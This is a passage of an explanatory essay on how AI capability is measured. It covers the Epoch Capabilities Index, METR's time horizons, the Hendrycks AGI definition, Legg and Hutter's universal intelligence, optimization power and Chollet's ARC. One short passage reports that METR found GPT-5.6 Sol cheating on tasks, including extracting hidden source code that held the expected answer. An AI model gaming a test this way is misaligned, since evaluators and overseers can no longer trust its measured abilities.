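Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, starts from the simpler idea that a model's score rises in a straight line with its capability, but stays at 0% when the benchmark is too hard and at 100% when it is too easy. The logistic curve smooths the corners where the line meets these limits. Epoch AI's *Overview* discloses that Google DeepMind funded the paper and that some DeepMind researchers helped write it, but the index belongs to Epoch AI alone.

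With α = 1, a model whose capability is 2 units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 88%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and one whose capability is 1 unit below the difficulty should score 27%.

The same arithmetic can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose that an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0, so its capability is also 0. A middle model scores 88% on that benchmark, which gives it a capability of 2. It also scores 27% on a harder benchmark, which must therefore have a difficulty of 3. A new model then scores 88% on the harder benchmark, which gives it a capability of 5. The new model is 5 units above the old one, and the formula predicts that it would score over 99% on the easy benchmark.

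This link depends on the middle model's scores being typical of its ability. If its developer had trained it specifically for the harder benchmark and it had scored 50% instead of 27%, the estimates would be 2 for the benchmark's difficulty and 4 for the new model's capability, even though the new model was the same. In practice, Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from many overlapping scores, so one odd result has less influence. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores close to 0% or 100% give little information about how far a model is from a benchmark's difficulty.

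The slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of about 145, but a model needs to gain about 13 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 points on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose index scores are close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

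The scale's zero and unit are conventions. Epoch AI stretches and shifts the raw results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. Lewis notes that an earlier version gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7. The table shows some of Epoch AI's published scores for models released up to mid-2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 |
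| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The gap between the scores of GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 is far larger than the uncertainty in either, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro score too close together for the index to settle which is more capable. A model's score can also change even if the model hasn't, because each new result leads to a new estimate of everything else. Epoch AI has published scores of both 154.0 and 153.1 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

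Lee's later update, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places. Epoch AI also concludes from these scores that AI progress sped up from 2024, which depends on a point representing the same amount of progress anywhere on the index.

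### What a single number leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) examined what remained after accounting for general capability. The first component captured about half the variance, less than in the studies with fewer benchmarks. The benchmarks that contributed most to this component all had positive weights, so a model that improved on any of them would score higher on it.

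The second component was much smaller and barely distinguishable from chance. It gave positive weights to agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to some tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The analyst's colleague saw the results and said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. The component matched Anthropic's perceived priorities, which suggests that developers can steer their models towards some abilities more than others.

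Newer models show a similar difference. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general score of 170 would be expected to do. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points overall but trailed it by 3 in software engineering, so someone choosing a model to write code would have done better to ignore the general ranking.

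Krakauer looked for specialisation differently, by removing the first component from the scores on five benchmarks and checking which of the remainders still correlated. Seven of the ten pairs correlated negatively, and the average correlation across all ten was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one, but removing the first component would produce about the same average whether or not such abilities exist. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so the five remainders for each model must add up to nearly zero. Any five quantities with equal variances that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

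The pairs that stayed positive are better evidence of specialisation. Scores on harder mathematics problems correlated with scores on doctoral-level science questions (0.59), and scores on grade-school arithmetic correlated with scores on writing short programs (0.53). This could reflect a difference between difficult reasoning and routine procedures, though 19 models are too few to be confident.

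The index also misses abilities that its benchmarks do not test. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field. Developers can train for particular benchmarks, which makes a model look more capable than it is. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Developers can also choose to publish only flattering results. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some tests itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

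A model can also rank high without being good enough for a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. This result does not contradict the ranking, because the index's formula does not specify the point at which a model could replace an employee.

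### Is it like human g?

Like human *g*, the common factor in AI systems reflects positive correlations between scores on nearly all tests. Researchers have reported the same pattern in dogs, orangutans and mice. In AI systems, as in people, these correlations do not prove that a single capacity causes them. Krakauer cites the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who argued in 1916 that scores will correlate even without a general ability if each test draws on many small mental processes and any two tests share some of them.

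AI systems' scores on different benchmarks could also rise together without a single general ability behind them. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world with a "contingent" one. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers improve them all because customers want them and developers can afford to provide them. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. Claude's weakness at advanced mathematics, despite Anthropic's success with agent tasks, is slight evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though that training might also improve other abilities.

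The difference matters when someone uses the index to predict an untested ability. In the deep world, a high score would be good evidence that the model has that ability, but in the contingent world it would be much weaker evidence unless developers had worked on the ability or something close to it.

A factor found in one population also may not hold in another. Just as human *g* describes only differences among people, the AI factor describes differences among language models that have similar designs, learn from much of the same text and come from developers who aim at the same benchmarks. It may not appear in a sample that includes both people and models. Most people can solve ARC-AGI's puzzles but would do little better than guess on doctoral-level science questions, and many models have shown the opposite pattern.

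Combining models and people in one sample can reverse the correlation between two tests. Suppose three models score 20, 30 and 40 on puzzles and 60, 70 and 80 on science, while three people score 80, 85 and 90 on puzzles and 25, 30 and 35 on science. The correlation between the tests is 1 within each group, but −0.86 across all six. A single factor could rank the models or the people correctly on both tests, but no single factor could do so for all six together.

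New training methods could weaken the factor even among models. Burnell and colleagues found that models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). In a possible recent example, Krakauer reports that the first component on four benchmarks accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after September 2024. That was when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

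That last figure comes from just four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to establish a second factor. Even unrelated random scores for four models on four tests would typically give a first component of about 60%. When Krakauer started with the oldest models and added newer ones in order of release, the first component stayed above 90% throughout. A wide range of release dates hides differences between models of the same generation, so a single scale is more reliable for comparing models released years apart than for choosing among current ones.

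In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that researchers should set out how they expect abilities to relate before they build tests for them. "Reasoning", for example, gets part of its meaning from its links with memory and with tasks such as completing a sequence. Freiesleben would start from the human pattern of links, including *g*, because people will interpret the word in human terms. He accepts, however, that reasoning may have different links in language models. Such links are easier to check in AI because a tester can give a model far more tests than a person would sit through.

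One such check would be to see whether the index predicts scores on an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for. Epoch AI suggests this as a way to tell the deep world from the contingent one. But outsiders do not know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a given model.

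## The view that human performance should supply the unit

Some researchers would state an AI system's ability in terms of human work, because most people have a fair idea of what a competent professional gets done in an afternoon. A manager who learns that a model usually finishes jobs that take a person ten minutes, and seldom finishes those that take a week, knows roughly what work to give it. By contrast, a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little to anyone who doesn't already know what models with similar scores can do.

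A unit of human work is easier to interpret than the points on Epoch AI's index, but it requires tasks that someone has timed people doing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that Epoch AI can pool many benchmarks because its points don't stand for anything outside the index.

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is estimated to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. GPT-4's is about four minutes. Using this measure assumes that long tasks are hard for AI systems because they are long. METR had some grounds for assuming this, since its blog post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often seem to have the skills for each step but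 struggle to string many steps together. If agents failed mainly for lack of knowledge, length would be a poor guide to difficulty, because even a very obscure question can take a person only a minute to look up.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in a paper also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to say which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One of the eight-hour tasks is to get a program that tests trading strategies to run thirty times faster. All answers are scored automatically.

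METR first times professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, as they do each task. It gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two people is the square root of the product of their times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The ordinary average would be two and a half hours, because it gives the slow worker more influence.

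The models then attempt the same tasks, running as agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, in which each model attempts each task in six separate runs, with limits on time and on how much text it can process. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating before finalizing the scores.

Next, METR fits a curve to each model's results. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian, slightly simplified, it is:

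ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

Here t is the task's length in human time and p is the model's chance of success, so p/(1 − p) is the odds. The number a is higher for more capable models, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, each doubling of length cuts the odds by the same factor. This is close to the item response model behind Epoch AI's index, except that it uses human time as the measure of each task's difficulty. METR gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones, so that a dozen crossword puzzles don't count as a dozen different kinds of work.

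The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The odds there are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). Suppose b is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is one hour. The model should then succeed at about 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. It should succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found roughly that ratio in the real data.

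METR explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. People often misread the horizon as the length of time that an AI system can work by itself. An agent's chance of success can also differ widely between tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length made the tasks it always failed hard for GPT-5, and the horizon can't be used to identify what it was.

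### From fifty minutes to a working week

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released from 2019 to early 2025. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. The leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach 167 hours, or one working month, between late 2028 and early 2031.

METR replaced the test suite in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because of confusing descriptions, errors in scoring programs, and tasks that were easy to cheat on. The table compares the two versions, with horizons in minutes.

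| | March 2025 suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed on people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times GPT-4's on the old suite and about 59 times on the new one, though neither model had changed. METR attributes most of the difference to the choice of tasks and to random variation between runs. It had no strict rule for choosing tasks, and the new ones probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but those margins were very wide. Even on the new suite, the upper limit of the margin for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate.

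The new suite was soon too easy as well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. The same month, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. Counting a run with cheating as a success overstates the model's ability to do the task as intended, but counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have done it honestly.

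METR published its next version in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new suite with much longer tasks and supplemented the time horizon with a capability index, the MCI. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold at the 2025 rate. If this continues, the horizon will reach a working month around the middle of 2027.

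Forecasters who trusted the older trend had expected a shorter horizon. According to a METR researcher's essay, *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, or about half a working week. Some of the difference may come from the change of tasks, as it did in January.

### Work that needs judgment

A scoring program can check whether code runs faster, but not whether a research idea is worth pursuing. Developers also find it easier to train models on work that a program can check, so progress on METR's older tasks might not carry over to work that it can't check. The November update therefore includes tasks that call for judgment.

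In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff rated the designs. Press accounts describe the outcome differently. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Faisal reports that they found none good enough for METR to use, which is a weaker claim. Both also report that Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were rated "clearly below the bar". The accounts may be compatible, because a design can pass a minimum standard without being one METR would adopt. The ratings are more informative than the verdict of "not useful", because they show that the models improved a good deal within a year.

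In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. METR had seen poor judgment in Claude Mythos 5 too, when the model focused on the wrong measures of success and prioritized the wrong information in an open-ended research task.

These tasks are still judged against human performance, but hours of human work no longer serve as the unit. A person who spends twice as long on an evaluation design doesn't reliably produce a better one, and some people would never produce a good one. METR's staff have to rate quality instead, and a step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no defined size. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study and especially to quantify. There are so few of them that nobody can yet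 draw a trend line like the one for software.

### Whose hours?

How long a task takes a human depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A job that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take a maintainer between about 27 minutes and about an hour and a half. The models' results on these problems were consistent with their time horizons when METR used the contractors' times, but not when it used the maintainers'.

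METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. This comparison is fair because the model doesn't know the project either, but it is less helpful to an employer who wants to know how much of an experienced employee's day a model could take over.

The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR typically had about four human attempts per task, and that for 29% of the tasks it had no valid human time and used an expert's value instead. The shortage is worst among long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates. Hiring several professionals for a week each is expensive, and many of them may fail the task. The measure is now most needed for long tasks,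 but there it relies largely on experts' guesses at how long a person would take.

Another difficulty is that METR's task lengths leave out failed human attempts. Of the 558 attempts that Kwa and colleagues used for the longer tasks, only 286 succeeded. Suppose four people try a task. One finishes in two hours, another finishes in four and a half, and the other two give up after eight. METR would record a length of three hours, though a typical person from that group would need longer.

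In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to see how much these problems matter. Allowing for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler also considered what would happen if all the human times were too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another. The horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

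The doubling time was much steadier and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the human times by the same factor doesn't change the number of doublings. If horizons rise from one hour to four, they have doubled twice. If all the human times were too short by a factor of 2.3, the true rise was from 2.3 hours to 9.2, which is still two doublings.

This protection fails if the error grows with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger contractors had tended to take on the harder tasks. If they had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's chart shows. The reanalysis therefore supports METR's claim about the pace of change on these tasks better than it supports any single horizon. (Whether doubling a model's horizon doubles its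 ability is a separate question.)

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. In later work, METR reports that performance is also substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

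METR replies that the trend may hold even if the level doesn't. Success rates rose at similar speeds on the messier and cleaner halves of the task suite. METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, although it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their checks could not rule out slower progress on the kinds of task that make up a software engineer's whole job.

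Newer evidence comes from inside the companies. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the longest real tasks their models could complete with 80% success. According to Faisal, the estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam compared them with the horizons predicted from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which were 33 and 41 times as long.

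Those ratios are weaker evidence against METR than they seem, because Naam compares real work with an extrapolation from another index, not with horizons that METR measured for those models. Part of the gap may also come from familiarity with the project. If the companies counted the time their own staff would need, the contractors' results suggest that familiarity alone could produce a factor of 5 to 18. Critics have also suggested that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would lower any model's success rate.

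Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated horizons did. Counting different people's time would not explain the slower growth if it only changed the horizon by a constant factor. The data cover only a few months at one company, but they are direct evidence against the idea that messy work lags behind clean work by a fixed factor.

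The choice of success rate matters almost as much as the choice of tasks. A 50% chance of success may be enough for a programmer who can check a model's work in a minute, but it is too low for running a payroll. If b is again 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about eight hours and a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. If the scoring program wrongly rejects correct answers on 1% of the tasks, even a perfect model can't score above 99%. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects the 99% horizon to do the same. That is plausible, but it extrapolates to the level of reliability that many employers require.

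### Ten human abilities

The other main human yardstick compares an AI system with a person one ability at a time. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the versatility and proficiency of its thinking. It takes its list of such an adult's abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which mental tests correlate with each other. The theory puts general ability at the top, a set of broad abilities below it and many narrow skills below those.

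Hendrycks and colleagues choose ten broad abilities, break each into narrower ones, and adapt human tests to measure them. Each broad ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI. They used this scale to score two models.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
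| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The main advantage of this approach is that it gives a profile of separate scores for different abilities, which neither a time horizon nor a general index provides. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, so an employer can tell that it might solve a hard equation one day and have no memory of it the next. The definition also partly addresses Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that "human-level" is vague, since it specifies which human and which abilities.

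Human performance doesn't determine how much each ability should count toward the total. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn against relying on the total alone, because a system could score 90 with no long-term memory storage, which they liken to amnesia. If each system were instead judged by its worst ability, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0, and GPT-5's thirty-point lead over GPT-4 would disappear.

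A deeper problem is that the list's ten abilities, like *g*, come from correlations among people, which may not hold among AI systems. Storing a memory and retrieving it later are closely connected in a person, but a language model can retrieve a great deal from its training and, by this scoring, store nothing new. The categories can still be a useful checklist.

A system may also reach the same result in a way that people can't. Developers can make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it a very large amount of text to work from at once, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide a real deficit. They have a point, because a model that must reread everything each time is slow and expensive and won't learn a job the way an employee does. But a workaround that succeeds is part of the system's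 capability, so someone who scores the missing ability at zero will underestimate what the whole system can do.

The scores also stop at the level of the well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so a later model that solves open problems could not score higher. Two systems could both score 57 even if one was far beyond any person in the abilities where it had full marks. A list of human abilities also leaves out abilities that people lack, such as running as thousands of copies that all start with the same knowledge.

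The time horizon is better in this respect because it has no fixed ceiling, but it has a similar limitation. METR confirmed that a person could complete each of the original 170 tasks, and a task that no person can do has no human completion time. The time horizon also excludes work that splits easily into independent parts. Under METR's rule, solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. The rule is sensible for measuring how well an agent handles long chains of dependent steps. But a developer can run a thousand copies of a model on those problems at once and have the answers the same day, while a single mathematician would need about six months of working time. The time horizon would be one hour in both cases.

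## The view that intelligence can be defined for any kind of mind

Some theorists try to avoid the limits of human-based measures by defining intelligence without mentioning humans or animals, so that one formula applies to a person, an octopus or a chess program. They have proposed measuring the reward a system earns across many environments, the improbability of the outcomes it produces, or how little it needs in order to learn.

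### Reward in every possible environment

The most general of these definitions comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) mathematically formalizes the informal idea of intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, sees the coins and earns a dollar if it was right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time, but an intelligent agent would notice biased coins and change its guess. Games, exams and jobs can all take this form, because the environment determines what earns a reward. An agent's universal intelligence is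 then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule that gives the chance of each observation and reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string usually needs a program about as long as itself. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's final score.

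Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, which is the correct answer on intelligence tests, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 as the next one.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An all-rounder that earns 0.6 in each scores about 0.094. A specialist that earns 1 in the most complex environment and 0.1 in the other two scores about 0.017. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's Deep Blue very low. They rank it below even a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, because that learner can exploit simple regularities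 in almost any environment.

The same weights make universal intelligence a poor guide to danger. If a bank's computer network takes a thousand more bits to describe than a coin game, its weight is 2^1,000 times smaller, so a system could learn to break into the bank with no visible change in its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A very high score would still show that an agent does well in most simple environments and many complex ones, but people would need a warning well before a system reached that score.

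Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested generating random programs, testing the agent in the environment that each one describes, and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness built a prototype test and used it to compare several simple learning programs (*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, 2011).

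### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore assumes a particular "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. If it takes 20 bits of code to translate programs from one such machine to another, an environment's complexity can differ by about 20 bits between them, which changes its weight by a factor of up to about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

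*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had designed to earn the highest possible score. Whatever action AIXI takes first, there is an environment that permanently gives no reward after that action and full reward after any other. Leike and Hutter chose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. If the environment gets 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

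Someone can also choose the reference machine to rig the measure in an agent's favour. For any agent that a computer could run, some reference machine brings its score as close to the maximum as desired, even if the agent does nothing at all. Such a machine gives great weight to an environment in which all reward ends the first time an agent departs from the favoured agent's usual behaviour.

If one model beats another on every test in an ordinary benchmark, it ranks higher however the tests are weighted. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can beat another in every computable environment, because for any agent there are environments that reward it and punish its rivals. The ranking of any two agents therefore always depends on how the environments are weighted, which is an exact form of the difficulty Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised about weighing mathematics against planning.

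The choice of machine matters much less for prediction. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that a different machine changes the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence only by a constant. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, but an agent can't learn what reward an action would bring if it never tries it. An agent that explores enough eventually comes close to the best reward still available to it, whichever machine its designer chose. But Leike and Hutter point out that such an agent must try actions it calculates are very likely to be disastrous, and that it can meet this standard while stuck in a trap.

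Nobody has found a rule that separates natural machines from contrived ones, such as the rigged machines that Leike and Hutter call unnatural. One could allow only machines with short translators to and from an agreed reference machine, but someone would still have to choose that machine.

### Bits of optimization

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed looking at outcomes instead of rewards. One lists all the outcomes that could have occurred, ranks them by the system's preferences, and finds what fraction are at least as good as the one it achieved. Its optimization power is the number of halvings needed to get down to that fraction:

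optimization power = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as preferred as the actual one)

A panel of ten on–off switches has 1,024 possible settings. If a system's goal is to have all ten on and it succeeds, it has reached a 1-in-1,024 outcome, which scores 10 bits. If it gets only nine on, 11 settings are at least as good, so the result scores about 6.5 bits. The calculation works for any kind of system, including a person, a program or natural selection.

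This measure does require knowing what the system prefers. If the system preferred every switch off, the setting with all ten on would score 0 bits, because every possible setting would be at least as good. The measure also requires a baseline for how likely each outcome would be without the system. Counting the settings treats them as equally likely. If each switch is on 90% of the time anyway, all ten are on about 35% of the time, and that setting scores only 1.5 bits when the system prefers it.

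Both are hard to supply for a language model. Developers train a model first to predict text, then to please human raters and pass automatic checks, and each user adds instructions. None of these gives a complete ranking of outcomes that is clearly the model's. Testers could use the user's ranking instead, but that would measure how well the model carries out requests and miss any skill at pursuing aims the user doesn't know about.

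Suppose a model writes a 500-token essay from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. If the baseline treats every sequence of tokens as equally likely, the best possible essay scores about 8,300 bits. But nearly all sequences are gibberish, so any fluent essay scores thousands of bits, and one that only one in a million fluent essays can match scores just 20 bits more. Using a weaker model's essays as the baseline removes the gibberish, but the score then depends on the weaker model. Testers would also have to read about a million of its essays to find one as good.

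A system that can bring about very unlikely outcomes, even when people try to stop it, is close to what people fear from advanced AI. But bits measure how improbable an outcome is, not how harmful it is. A solved Rubik's Cube is one arrangement in 43 quintillion, or about 65 bits, while entering the correct six-digit code to a safe is about 20 bits, even though opening the safe could do more harm.

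### Efficiency at learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data, or by building the solution in. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Without some refinements, his formula is:

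intelligence = the average over tasks of w · G/(P + E)

G is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. P is how much relevant knowledge the system's makers built in, and E is how much relevant experience the system has had. The weight w is the value placed on reaching a given level of skill at the task.

Suppose two programs become equally good at a new game, with w equal to 1 and G equal to 0.8. One had little built-in knowledge and practised briefly (P = 0.1, E = 0.3), so it scores 2. The other had five times as much built-in knowledge and practice, so it scores 0.4. Chen and colleagues take the opposite view, that learning speed doesn't matter.

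Chollet also defined G, P and E through the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute them exactly. E is hard to estimate even roughly for a model trained on trillions of words, most of them undisclosed. The definition still depends partly on humans, because Chollet held that a test needs a stated range of tasks, and he chose the range that people can handle.

His practical substitute is a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where an unstated rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles draw only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which should keep P small and similar for everyone. Each puzzle has its own rule, which should keep E small.

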